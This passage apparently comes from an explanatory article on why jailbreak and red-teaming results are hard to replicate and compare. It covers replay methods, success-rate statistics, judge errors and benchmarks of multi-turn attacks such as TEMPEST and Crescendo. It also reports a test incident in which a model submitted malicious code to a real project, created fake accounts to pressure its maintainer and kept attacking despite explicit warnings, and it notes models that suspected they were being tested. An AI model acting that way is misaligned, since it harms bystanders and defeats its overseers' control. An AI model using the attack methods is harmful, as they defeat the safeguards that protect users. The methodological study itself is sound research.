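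After someone reports a jailbreak, the developer may retrain the model, change the system prompt or add a filter that blocks the reported conversation, which complicates replication. If a second tester then gets a refusal, that doesn't show that the first result was wrong or that the weakness is gone, since a narrow filter might block the recorded wording but miss a slightly different one.

How much a model reasons before it answers can also matter. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked no worse than after training on correct advice alone, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew.

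Kaplan deliberately damaged a small model, so the size of the effect may differ in commercial systems. Even so, two testers could disagree about the same model because one had reasoning switched off.

### Testing through an app and through an API

People usually talk to a model through an app or website. Researchers more often send messages from their own programs through an *API* (application programming interface). This is cheaper and lets them write the system prompt, supply the whole conversation history and often set the temperature.

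App users get the company's system prompt, filters and routing along with the model. Kirgis and colleagues report that OpenAI said it might move sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model, and they found no sign that the same router operates when a developer requests GPT-4o through the API. If the app has a memory feature, it can also add information from earlier chats, so the model may receive different inputs from two users who type the same first message.

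Kirgis and colleagues measured the difference by holding 14 conversations of 20 turns in each of four conditions. A language model wrote the user's messages, and research assistants pasted them into ChatGPT by hand for the app conditions. Two assistants graded every reply, rating the strength of each instance of a harmful or helpful behaviour from 1 to 3. The table shows the average total per turn.

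| Model | Harmful, API | Harmful, app | Helpful, API | Helpful, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.70 | 7.40 | 0.29 | 2.39 |
| GPT-5 | 1.95 | 2.26 | 5.05 | 3.22 |

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the app, and the gap in harmful behaviour was about 2.7 times its standard error. Testing only through the API would have overstated the danger to app users. GPT-5 seemed to behave slightly better through the API, but that difference could be chance because there were so few conversations. A correction that worked for one model would therefore be wrong for the other.

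The experiment doesn't show which part of the app made the difference. OpenAI presented the API versions as the models behind ChatGPT, and Kirgis and colleagues assumed this was true. The simulated user also reacted to each reply, so the conversations diverged from the first turn. Memory wasn't responsible, because the researchers used temporary chats to keep one conversation from affecting the next.

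Whether to test through an API or the app depends on the purpose. A tester needs the control that an API offers to find out whether a change of wording affects a model, but needs to test the app to support a claim about what the public will experience.

### What can a tester control?

Hydari and Iqbal sort the sources of variation in AI systems by where they enter, such as token sampling, the server or the stored context, and note what a user can control or replay in each case. In conversational safety tests, what a tester can control or replay depends mostly on who runs the model.

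| Source of variation | Open model on the tester's own machine | Hosted model through an API | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | Remove with temperature 0, or fix the seed | Reduce if the settings allow it, then average | Average over repeats |
| Rounding | Remove with batch-invariant software on the same hardware | Average over repeats | Average over repeats |
| System prompt | Remove or record | Record the tester's own prompt | Usually hidden |
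| Memory of earlier chats | Absent unless the tester adds it | Record anything the tester's program adds | Switch off if possible, and record the setting |
| Model version | Keep a copy of the files | Record the dated version | Record the displayed name, date and time |
| Filters and routing | Absent unless the tester adds them | Partly hidden | Mostly hidden |

Removing all the randomness is useful for checking a recorded result, but it doesn't show how often an attack works. At temperature 0 on a perfectly repeatable server, the five-message example would either succeed every time or fail every time, although the attack works 23% of the time at the settings people actually use. Estimating that rate requires running the conversation repeatedly at those settings, starting from the first message each time.

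Averaging works well for causes that vary from one run to the next, such as random draws and server load, but not for an update that affects every run after a certain date. If a tester tries one wording on Monday and another on Tuesday, even a thousand repeats of each can't separate the effect of the wording from that of an update on Monday night. Alternating the two wordings throughout both days largely solves this, because any update then affects both.

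Comparisons with an older test are harder because nobody can go back and alternate between the two. A tester can still run what Kaplan calls a "null test", which draws two samples of replies from the same model and measures the gap between them. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from March and June 2023, they also asked the same version twice, and Kaplan notes that the two sets of answers differed at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. A change between two dates that is no bigger than the gap within one version is weak evidence of an update.

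## What can someone else repeat of a human tester's result?

A second tester can usually resend the messages from a successful conversation, but can rarely repeat the search that led to it. That search includes every approach the first tester tried and dropped, which published transcripts seldom show. One transcript can prove that a model can fail in a certain way. To work out how often it fails, the second tester also needs to know how many attempts were unsuccessful.

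### What a transcript leaves out

A human tester's result consists of the tester's choices, the attempts they discarded, the transcript of the conversation that worked, and someone's judgement that the reply was harmful. Readers usually see only the transcript and the judgement.

Li, Han and colleagues published a survey of the Scale AI testers who produced the Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks dataset. One tester said that a single garbled reply spoiled the rest of a conversation, so they had to restart it or "fork" it (go back to an earlier point). Another suspected that a model could still recall messages removed by forking. This tester sometimes sent messages on harmless topics, such as sheep in New Zealand, to put some distance between attempts, but didn't know whether that helped. Someone reading the transcript couldn't tell either whether the jailbreak depended on those messages.

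The testers' explanations of what worked are also inconclusive. Two testers who attacked the same model disagreed about whether fictional framings worked. A comment on that model mentions a tactic that testers were apparently no longer allowed to use, so the rules may have changed during the project.

Automated tests produce better records, which give some idea of how much a search discards. In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, Young (2025) ran an automated multi-turn attack on ten models and counted 31,208 messages sent to them. The stored conversations contain only 7,247 of these, or 23%. For one model, GLM-4.6, the stored conversations average 2.4 messages per harmful goal, but the program sent about 24. Someone reading only the stored conversations would think the model had complied almost immediately.

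### One success is not a success rate

Suppose a tester restarts the same conversation until it works and publishes only the successful version. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that the first success comes on attempt $N$ is:

$$P(N) = (1-p)^{N-1}\,p$$

The best single estimate of $p$ is then $1/N$. The uncertainty is large, as these 95% intervals show:

| Attempt that first succeeded | Plausible success rates |
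|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% to 100% |
| 10th | 0.25% to 34% |
| 100th | 0.025% to 3.7% |

The published transcript could be the same in all three cases. Human testers also learn from unsuccessful attempts, so their later attempts should be more likely to succeed than their first. The number of attempts is therefore only a rough guide to the model's failure rate, but without it a reader can't tell a model that fails almost every time from one that fails once in a thousand attempts.

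A single successful jailbreak can refute a claim that a model never produces a certain kind of material, provided that the transcript is complete and the output was judged correctly. It also gives the developer something specific to investigate. But it can't show whether one model is safer than another, or whether an update helped.

If a second tester resends the messages 20 times without success, the failures rule out only success rates above about 14% (with 95% confidence), so they don't refute the original transcript.

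### The Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks dataset

In 2024, Li, Han and colleagues tested four defences, all built on the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 240 harmful goals from HarmBench. They report that human attacks had success rates of over 70% against defences where automated attacks had single-digit rates, though the individual results are more mixed.

| Defence | Human testers | At least one of six automated attacks |
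|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (developers' own tests) |

The human testers' success rate exceeded 70% for three of the four defences, including DERTA, against which the automated attacks also did well. The headline contrast between human and automated attacks fits only LAT and CYGNET. On LAT, each automated attack on its own stayed below 10%. The automated figures for CYGNET come from an earlier paper by its developers, who may have used a different system prompt.

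Li, Han and colleagues warn against treating these gaps as a direct comparison between people and machines. The human testers could use several turns and choose among three temperatures, while every automated attack used a single turn. At least six people worked on each defence, and their skill varied.

The researchers released 537 successful conversations, containing 2,912 user messages. The rates in the table imply 685 successes in 960 combinations of goal and defence, so the release is missing at least 148 successful conversations and all 275 failures. The researchers removed many of the goals involving biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so the missing successes aren't a random selection. The release includes the system prompts, user messages, temperature, time taken, main tactic and tester's comments, but the researchers deleted all the models' replies.

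Other researchers can use the dataset for scripted replay, but not for fixed-history replay, which needs the model's original replies. Three of the defences are open, so a tester could at least resend the messages to the original model at the recorded temperature.

Rerunning the conversations on the original model would give a useful baseline. Every conversation in the dataset succeeded once, but some would fail on a second try even with the same model, because replies vary from run to run. If 30% of the conversations succeed on a new model, that figure should be compared with the share that still succeed on the original, which might be well below 100%.

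Later studies have mostly changed the conversations before using them. Ha and colleagues combined each one into a single message, as described earlier. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) translated the messages into Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiZulu and isiXhosa with Google Translate and set a minimum score for translation quality. These studies can show how well the same material works in a new form, but they don't check the original success rates.

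### Three ways to repeat a conversation

Fixed-history replay, scripted replay and adaptive repeats each answer a different question.

| Kind of repeat | What stays the same | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-history replay | All the messages, and every reply except the last | How often this exact history ends in a failure | A new model might never have written the recorded replies |
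| Scripted replay | The user's messages | How often this script works | A message may not fit the new replies, so confusion looks like safety |
| Adaptive repeat | The goals, procedure and budget | How often this way of testing finds a failure | A better or worse tester looks like a weaker or stronger model |

The problem with fixed-history replay is easiest to see when the model changes. In the detective novel example, suppose a new model almost always refuses to discuss who quarrelled with the host, and lists the three suspects only 2% of the time. A tester gives it the old conversation, in which "its" earlier reply already contains the list. It then names the culprit 60% of the time. A user who typed the same questions would get the culprit by this route only about 1.2% of the time:

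$$0.02 \times 0.60 = 0.012$$

The 60% figure is still relevant to someone using a developer interface, who can write the model's earlier replies, but it would be a bad estimate of the risk in an ordinary chat window.

Scripted replay, by contrast, tends to underestimate a new model's vulnerability, because a low success rate may only mean that the recorded messages no longer fit the conversation. One of the Scale AI testers described questioning a model and then building an attack on information in its answer. If a new model gives different information, the recorded follow-up is useless, but a tester who could adapt might still succeed.

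### When other models inherit the record

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, replayed a real incident with altered wording in 2026. In July, during one of its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The number of runs is unknown in most published cases, but according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

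This was an agent task rather than a chat, and the model worked through many steps with software tools. In long tasks like this, software periodically replaces the earlier record with a summary. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code, edited it, and let the model continue from this fixed history for up to 50 turns. They simulated the results of its actions, so nothing reached the internet.

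The edits suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Even with 16 of these edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section with the words "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

It took far fewer wording edits to change what the model said than to change what it did. After about four edits, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to say, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. A tester who relied on its answers would have concluded that a few edits had fixed the problem. The results also depended on which question the models were asked. With one version of the question, six of seven models often attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause harm. When the question was whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in only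 three models.

The other six models had to resume from a record that Mythos 5 had produced. All but Claude Opus 5.5 frequently continued the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 new simulated scenarios, which also began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

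This contrast suggests that many models will continue an attack already under way in their record but will rarely get that far by themselves. The comparison isn't clean, because the scenarios differed in other ways. For instance, when GPT-5.5 didn't go through with an attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might have scored above zero in easier scenarios. Still, estimates of these models' attack rates based only on the inherited record would probably have been far too high.

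A replay may also look artificial to the model. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the incident replays because it so often reasoned that its surroundings were simulated. Newer Anthropic models attacked less in the 100 scenarios but also suspected more often that they were in an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

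### Repeating the procedure

An adaptive repeat is easier when a program replaces the human tester, because the second team can run the same code. Young's December 2025 study used TEMPEST, an automated attack by Zhou and Arel. TEMPEST runs several conversations towards the same goal in parallel, drops the least promising and continues the rest.

Young used a modified version of the original code base and the same 100 harmful goals. But Young replaced GPT-4 with DeepSeek V3.1 as the attacker model, set the program so it could follow six branches instead of five, and tested ten target models that Zhou and Arel had not. Success rates ranged from 42% to 100%, with six of the ten models at 96% or higher. Zhou and Arel had reported 97% on two of their three models and 100% on the other.

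The repeat is good evidence that the method works on other models and when someone else uses it. It doesn't check the original figures, because Young didn't rerun any of the original three models. The lower rates on four of the new models could mean that those models were safer or that the new attacker was less effective against them. Running the new attacker on one of the old models would have helped separate these explanations. The change of attacker can't by itself explain the gap between the standard version of Kimi K2 (97%) and its reasoning version (42%), since both faced the same attacker.

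Even a detailed written procedure can leave it unclear how many messages were allowed per goal. Young describes up to six branches per goal with up to five turns each, which would allow 30 messages, yet GPT-OSS 20B received about 80 per goal. The settings also allow 12 active branches, which may account for the difference. For MiniMax M2, the average number of "turns to jailbreak" is 22.7, far above the five-turn limit. That figure equals the model's 2,266 stored messages divided by all 100 goals, including the 45 on which the attack failed, so it can't be the length of a typical successful conversation. A second team could settle such questions by reading the published code, but it would have no comparable record of a human tester's habits.

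The whole experiment took 14 days and cost about $2,400. Li, Han and colleagues estimate that human red-teaming costs orders of magnitude more than automated attacks, which helps explain why few people repeat it.

### Repeating the judgement

A result sometimes fails to hold up because the original reply was less harmful than it looked. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated harmful requests into languages with little training data. They reported a 43% success rate for Scots Gaelic and printed part of a reply in which GPT-4 appeared to give instructions for making a bomb.

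Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce this in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. They found that the full replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent, and that those about explosives contained nothing anyone could act on. The shortened example had made the attack look more successful than it was.

The original rules for judging replies counted pure nonsense as "unclear", but a reply could count as a success if it stayed on topic and proposed at least one action that brought the user closer to the harmful goal. A vague answer with one relevant suggestion might pass under these rules and fail under stricter ones. Souly and colleagues describe the outcome of their repeat but give no success rate, so we can't tell how far the 43% would have fallen. GPT-4 may also have changed between the two tests.

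They later developed a scoring method that gives credit only for specific and convincing information. It was still in use in October 2026, when *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reprinted its instructions.

This was a single-message attack, and anyone with translation software could generate the replies again. If the researchers had withheld the last reply in a long manual conversation, a judgement about it would be much harder to check, because a second tester might never get the model back to the same point.

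### Do old scripts stop working?

Fixed test cases can become ineffective within a year, although the clearest evidence comes from a test unrelated to jailbreaking. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 73 conversations published in February 2024. In each one, the user wrongly disputes a correct answer, and the model fails if it gives in. Four of the five newer models failed at most 1.4% of the time, and the fifth, Mistral 7B v0.3, failed 20.6%.

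The weakness hadn't disappeared. The team trained attacker models to write new challenges, and the better of their two versions made the five models give in between 21% and 58% of the time. This comparison favours the attackers, which were trained on the same 73 questions and used a few thousand queries to the target. But it shows that a model can score almost perfectly on an old script and still have a failure that a tester could find.

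The results were different for their second task, which tested whether a model ignored a preference the user had mentioned earlier, such as a dietary restriction. The fixed cases still produced failure rates of 35% to 40% on the three smallest models, compared with 15% to 25% for the trained attackers. These rates are rough because there were only 20 cases, but they are a reason to doubt that all fixed tests stop finding failures so quickly.

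Huang and colleagues also tested jailbreaking, but without any fixed conversations for comparison. They class the Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks dataset as static, and its scripts could well stop working in the same way, since each one suited the replies of a 2024 model. Later models may also be trained on public test material, a possibility Young raises about the 100 goals in the TEMPEST study. If an old script stops working, the new model resists that script, but a tester needs an adaptive test to learn whether the underlying weakness is gone.

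### Withheld prompts

Researchers have good reasons to withhold some of what a second tester would need. The full transcript of a successful jailbreak shows other people how to repeat it, and the model's last reply may contain dangerous information.

Li, Han and colleagues argued that releasing their dataset added little risk, because many similar collections were already public. They still removed the replies and the most sensitive goals, had lawyers check the release against export controls, and informed the developers of the defences. People who want the full set of messages must apply for access and may use it only for non-commercial research. Young held back the prompts that attackers could most easily reuse, and offers redacted logs to researchers with suitable credentials. (The paper is inconsistent about this, since it also lists complete conversation histories among the published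 files.)

Outsiders can't fully check a result without the exact prompts and the model's replies. A single word can sometimes determine whether a model refuses, so a redacted or paraphrased prompt is a different test. If a repeat with such a prompt fails, nobody can tell whether the original claim was wrong or the change in wording mattered. If the replies are missing, readers have to trust the original judge.

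There are ways to reduce this problem. AISI and Anthropic let a small number of researchers at both organisations read the unredacted transcripts of the July incident, and AISI also shared them with METR, an independent evaluator. This allows a real check, but the public has to trust the people who do it. Souly and colleagues instead chose questions that anyone with internet access could answer well within an hour, so publishing a model's replies would reveal little new information. But such questions leave out the specialised knowledge that makes some jailbreaks most dangerous.

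JailbreakBench, the source of the goals in the TEMPEST study, has a standard procedure and rules for submitting attacks so that others can reproduce them. *JailbreakEval* (2024) credits these rules with making results more transparent. But everyone who uses JailbreakBench's standard judge could still reproduce the same mistake, because, as *JailbreakEval* points out, making a judge standard doesn't guarantee that it is accurate.

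The reasons for withholding prompts don't apply to the number of attempts. Knowing that a tester restarted 40 times, or that three people gave up before a fourth succeeded, would hardly help anyone attack a model. Young withheld the most reusable prompts but published the total number of queries for each model, including those in abandoned branches. Human testers could do the same if they counted their restarts as they worked.

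## When can two attack success rates be compared?

Two attack success rates (ASRs) can be compared only if they estimate the same quantity and both estimate it accurately. Many published comparisons violate at least one of these conditions. When Zhang and colleagues gave five multi-turn attack methods equal budgets and the same judges, one method's success rate against GPT-4o fell from 86.8% to 17.6%, and a method that had ranked fourth moved to first.

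### What does the rate estimate?

The two conditions come from Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They liken an ASR to a survival rate in a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients survive for two years on a new treatment and 40% survive for three years on the standard one. We can't tell from these figures which treatment is better, however many patients took part.

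Four choices determine what a jailbreak test's attack success rate estimates. The *goals* are the harmful requests that the test is supposed to represent. The *conditions* include the attacker's budget and knowledge. The *success criterion* defines which replies count as failures of the model, and the *counting rule* turns the results of several attempts into one result per goal. Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing rates. The first, "conceptual coherence", is that comparing the two underlying quantities would make sense even if we knew both exactly. The second, "measurement validity", is that each test measures its quantity correctly. A tester who only wants to show that a failure is possible needs just one correctly judged success.

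Two models' attack success rates may not be comparable even when both models are given the same test. If a developer has trained one of them on the test prompts, its score no longer reflects how it would handle new ones. Rates from different tests can sometimes be compared. To compare how a chatbot handles toxic speech in English and in French, a tester needs different prompts for each language but the same definition of toxic speech.

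The requests can also make a test invalid. In 2024 Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods using 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies. Without any jailbreak, models complied with between 31% and 52% of them. These rates may overstate how unsafe the models were, because some requests did not clearly violate the policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that complying would clearly violate it in one case, would clearly not violate it in two, and was borderline in the other seven.

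Comparisons between kinds of harm have a similar problem. If a test's hate speech questions are blunt and its fraud questions are subtle, a model may refuse more of the hate speech questions without being any safer on that subject.

### One attempt or many?

The counting rule alone can turn a very low rate into a very high one. If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds is:

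$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1-p)^K$$

If each of 392 independent attempts has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98$, or 98%. The 1% is a *one-shot rate* and the 98% is an *any-of-K rate*, with K = 392.

In 2023 Yangsibo Huang and colleagues introduced Generation Exploitation, an attack that leaves the request unchanged but varies the settings that control how a model picks its words. They drew eight replies with each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most harmful-looking reply, and a judge decided whether it counted as a success. The attack succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for GCG, an older attack that adds a computer-optimised string of characters to the request. But GCG got only one reply per request. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison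 would also have given GCG 392 attempts per request, using the different strings it produces as it runs.

The number of attempts also affects how far apart two models appear. This table applies the formula to two invented models, one with a 1% chance of failing on each attempt and the other with a 5% chance.

| Attempts per request | First model | Second model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 4 points |
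| 10 | 10% | 40% | 31 points |
| 50 | 39% | 92% | 53 points |
| 392 | 98% | 100% | 2 points |

A study with one attempt and a study with 392 attempts would both find little difference in percentage points, while a study with 50 attempts would find a very large one.

Two models' ranking can change with the number of attempts, even when both get the same number. Suppose model A always complies with 25% of requests and never with the rest, while model B has an independent 10% chance of complying with any request on each attempt. With one attempt per request, A complies more often, at 25% to B's 10%. With 50 attempts, A still complies with 25% of requests, but B complies at least once with 99.5%. The chance of at least one success in K attempts has to be calculated separately for each request, so calculating the overall rate requires knowing how the chances vary between requests, not just the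 average one-attempt rate.

Chouldechova and colleagues observed a milder version of this effect in Llama 2 13B Chat. They drew 49 replies per request at each of many settings. The one-shot rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the any-of-49 rate rose steadily with temperature. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed, but gave a small chance of success to some that had almost none at lower temperatures, and a small chance is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 attempts.

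They also tested whether elaborate jailbreaks do better than simply asking again. They sent Chu and colleagues' 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with no jailbreak and a temperature of 2.0. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods had scored 88% on this model with a similar number of attempts, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The comparison is only approximate because the two studies used different judges. The 83% also includes some harmless requests, so it doesn't mean the model gave dangerous help that often. Still, a researcher who reports an any-of-50 rate for a new jailbreak should show that it beats 50 plain requests.

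Two studies can both report a "Top-1" attack success rate but count successes differently. Chu and colleagues count a request as a success if any version of the attack works on it. *GPTFuzzer* calculates a separate rate for each attack template and reports the highest. If one template works on half the requests and another works on the other half, the first rule gives 100% and the second gives 50%.

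### How do the judge's mistakes change the result?

Even with the same goals, conditions and counting rule, a judge can make two equally safe models look different. Let $a$ be the true success rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of other replies that it wrongly counts as successes. For one attempt per request, the expected result is:

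$$\text{expected ASR} = \text{TPR} \times a + \text{FPR} \times (1-a)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true attack success rate (ASR) of 50% and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each, but the expected ASR is 46% for one system and 60% for the other. The error rates in this table are calculated from those figures.

| System | TPR | FPR | Judge's accuracy | Expected ASR |
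|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 76% | 16% | 80% | 46% |
| Second | 90% | 30% | 80% | 60% |

The judge misses more real successes from the first system and raises more false alarms about the second. Its overall accuracy is the same for both, so a tester who checked only accuracy would not notice the problem.

False positives matter most when the true success rate is low, because most replies are then harmless. Suppose two models both have a true rate of 10%, and the judge recognises 90% of the real successes from each. If its false positive rate is 2% for the first model and 6% for the second, their expected ASRs are 10.8% and 14.4%, so the second model's is a third higher even though the true rates are equal.

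Repeated attempts make this error larger. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, a request that never gets a harmful reply still has a 39% chance of counting as a success after 50 attempts and a 98% chance after 392. These chances are the same as if the model itself had failed 1% of the time. This is another reason for caution about the 83% result for plain requests. Text generated at temperature 2.0 is often disjointed, and the judge had 50 chances to mistake some of it for harmful content.

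Judges make different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, whose two judges often mistook one kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely did so with other models. In the same paper, changing the judge changed which of two Claude models had the higher attack success rate. With a rule-based judge, the attack succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%. Unless the two judges applied different definitions of success, at least one of them must have been badly wrong about at least one of the models.

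Judge errors can distort comparisons between attacks. An attack that adds nonsense strings to its prompts may produce more confused replies than one written in ordinary language. If the judge tends to score confused replies as compliant, the first attack will look more effective than it is.

### What happens when five attacks get equal treatment?

Zhang and colleagues measured how much budgets and judges affect results by running five attacks on the same 159 harmful goals from HarmBench. The attacks were Crescendo, FITD, X-Teaming, ActorBreaker and Chain of Attack (CoA). CoA prepares a sequence of messages and monitors how close the replies come to the harmful goal.

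The study first gave each attack a budget based on its original design, up to 50 exchanges with the model. It then limited every attack to ten exchanges, with at most three retries per turn and no fresh start after a failure. Both setups allowed five turns. The study also counted successes in two ways, either by the attack's own judge or by requiring three judges to agree.

This table gives the ASR against GPT-4o under all four combinations.

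| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Equal budget, own judge | Original budget, three judges | Equal budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| FITD | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

From the first column to the last, CoA drops from first to third and FITD from third to fifth, while Crescendo rises from fourth to first. A reader who saw only the first column would probably have concluded that Crescendo, the oldest and simplest of these attacks, was out of date.

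The attacks' success rates fell for different reasons. FITD's rate fell by only 7.5 points under the smaller budget but by 69.2 points when all three judges had to agree. FITD's own judge was unusually lenient on its conversations. CoA's judge, which was also lenient in general, recorded less than half as many successes on them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a judge designed for a particular attack can become too closely fitted to it.

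Some of FITD's loss may also come from stopping early. If an attack ends as soon as its own judge reports a success, a lenient judge will end some conversations before they produce anything a stricter judge would count. FITD might have scored above 17.6% if it had used a stricter judge during the attack.

ActorBreaker depended much more on its budget. It originally had five lines of approach to each goal, but only one under the equal budget, which arguably removes the main idea of the method. The low score reflects how well ActorBreaker does in a short search, and switching approaches may still help an attacker with more time.

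Crescendo's success rate rose from 74.2% to 79.3% when its budget shrank, probably by chance. With 159 goals, the standard error of that difference is about 4.7 points if we treat the runs as independent. By the same calculation, Crescendo's final lead of 7.5 points over X-Teaming is only 1.4 times its standard error, so the data don't firmly establish which attack is best. The change in FITD's position is far too large to explain by chance.

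Requiring three judges to agree doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either. It removes many false alarms but rejects a real success if any one judge misses it. The judges were also not fully independent. All three were GPT-4o with different instructions, so any flaw in the model itself would affect every verdict. In this table, GPT-4o was also judging its own replies, and Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that language-model judges favour their own output.

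The ranking of the attacks also depends on the target model. Against GPT-5, with equal budgets and three judges, X-Teaming had the highest success rate at 25.2%, followed by Crescendo at 18.3%. But GPT-5 resisted better than GPT-4o in all 20 comparisons, which covered five attacks, two budgets and two ways of judging. We can therefore be much more confident that GPT-5 is harder to jailbreak than GPT-4o than we can be in any ranking of the attacks. How much harder is less certain, since the gap ranged from 5.6 to 54.5 percentage points.

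### Can we trust a ranking of 15 models?

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) ranks 15 commercial models by multi-turn attack success rate, from 7.89% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88.30% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning switched off. Both researchers work for Cisco, which sells AI security products. In its summary of the results, Cisco argues that protection has to come from outside the model, through measures such as monitoring and guardrails, and mentions its product Cisco AI Defense. This commercial interest is a reason to check the claims carefully, but it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

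The ranking meets part of the first condition because, according to Cisco, every model faced the same set of prompts in the same testing software. Its rates are therefore more comparable with each other than figures from 15 separate papers would be. They are less comparable with the rates from Zhang and colleagues, who report the share of *goals* achieved, while Conley and Chang report the share of *attacks* that succeeded.

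Conley and Chang give each rate an approximate 95% confidence interval, about two standard errors either side, which covers the random error from testing a limited number of attacks. Each of the 15 models faced about 466 of the 6,986 attacks, so GPT-5.4's rate of 24.68% has a margin of error of about 3.9 points. Six models, from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Haiku 4.5, scored between 11.16% and 13.53%, so their order could easily be due to chance.

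The intervals also treat every attack as independent, but the 6,986 attacks came from only 1,456 conversations, about 4.8 per conversation, and attacks in the same conversation may tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, the effective sample size would be the number of conversations, and GPT-5.4's margin of error would grow to about 8.6 points. The gap between it and Claude Opus 4.6 (16.20%) would then shrink from 3.2 standard errors to 1.5. The large gaps would remain even then, with Gemini 3 Pro (73.35%) still more than four standard errors above the model with the next-highest rate.

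Intervals of this kind don't cover errors in judging. Conley and Chang took the success labels from Cisco's existing data without rechecking them, and they say the labels' reliability is outside the scope of their report. If two models had true attack success rates near 10% and their false positive rates differed by only 4 points, their measured success rates would differ by about 3.6 points, which is more than the whole spread among those six models.

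Judge errors also affect Cisco's broader conclusion that none of the models is safe under repeated attack. If a model never failed, its expected ASR would equal the judge's false positive rate. For the conclusion to hold for Nova 2 Lite, that rate must be clearly below 7.89%. If Nova 2 Lite faced an equal share of the attacks, fewer than 40 were recorded as successful against it, so this would be easy to check.

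The choice of prompts also adds uncertainty. Cisco's team deliberately included prompts with high success rates, and Conley and Chang warn that the results don't estimate how often failures happen in real use. If some prompts were chosen because they worked on particular models, attacks on those models would succeed more often than they would with a fresh set. The samples for each kind of harm are also small. Attacks about murder succeeded 61.33% of the time and attacks about bomb threats 3.70%, but these rates come from only 75 and 54 attacks across all 15 models, and the prompts may not have been equally difficult.

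The tests used the models without the system prompts and filters of a finished product, and settings can greatly affect the results. Turning on reasoning cut Grok 4.1 Fast's attack success rate from 88.30% to 43.47%. This is one of the strongest comparisons in the report because the model and prompts stayed the same and the gap is far larger than the sampling error. Judge error alone could explain the gap only if the judge had treated the two sets of replies very differently.

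Single-turn and multi-turn rates are harder to compare because a multi-turn attack gives the attacker several chances. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 2.19% of single prompts and 11.16% of multi-turn attacks, about five times the rate. Five independent chances at 2.19% would produce at least one success 10.5% of the time, even if earlier messages had no effect on later ones. Real attempts aren't independent, so this calculation doesn't explain the increase, but it shows how much of it might come from counting an attack as successful if any attempt works. Nova 2 Lite's rate fell from 34.05% on single prompts to 7.89% on multi-turn attacks. Extra chances can't explain a drop, so the two sets of attacks must have differed in other ways.

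News coverage can omit even more of the conditions. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) puts an 88% success rate in the headline and names ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in the summary. The figure matches the highest rate in Conley and Chang's report, but that rate was for Grok and covered a mixture of attacks, including attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. The highest rate for any Claude model was 16.20%.

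### Do equal budgets understate a determined attacker?

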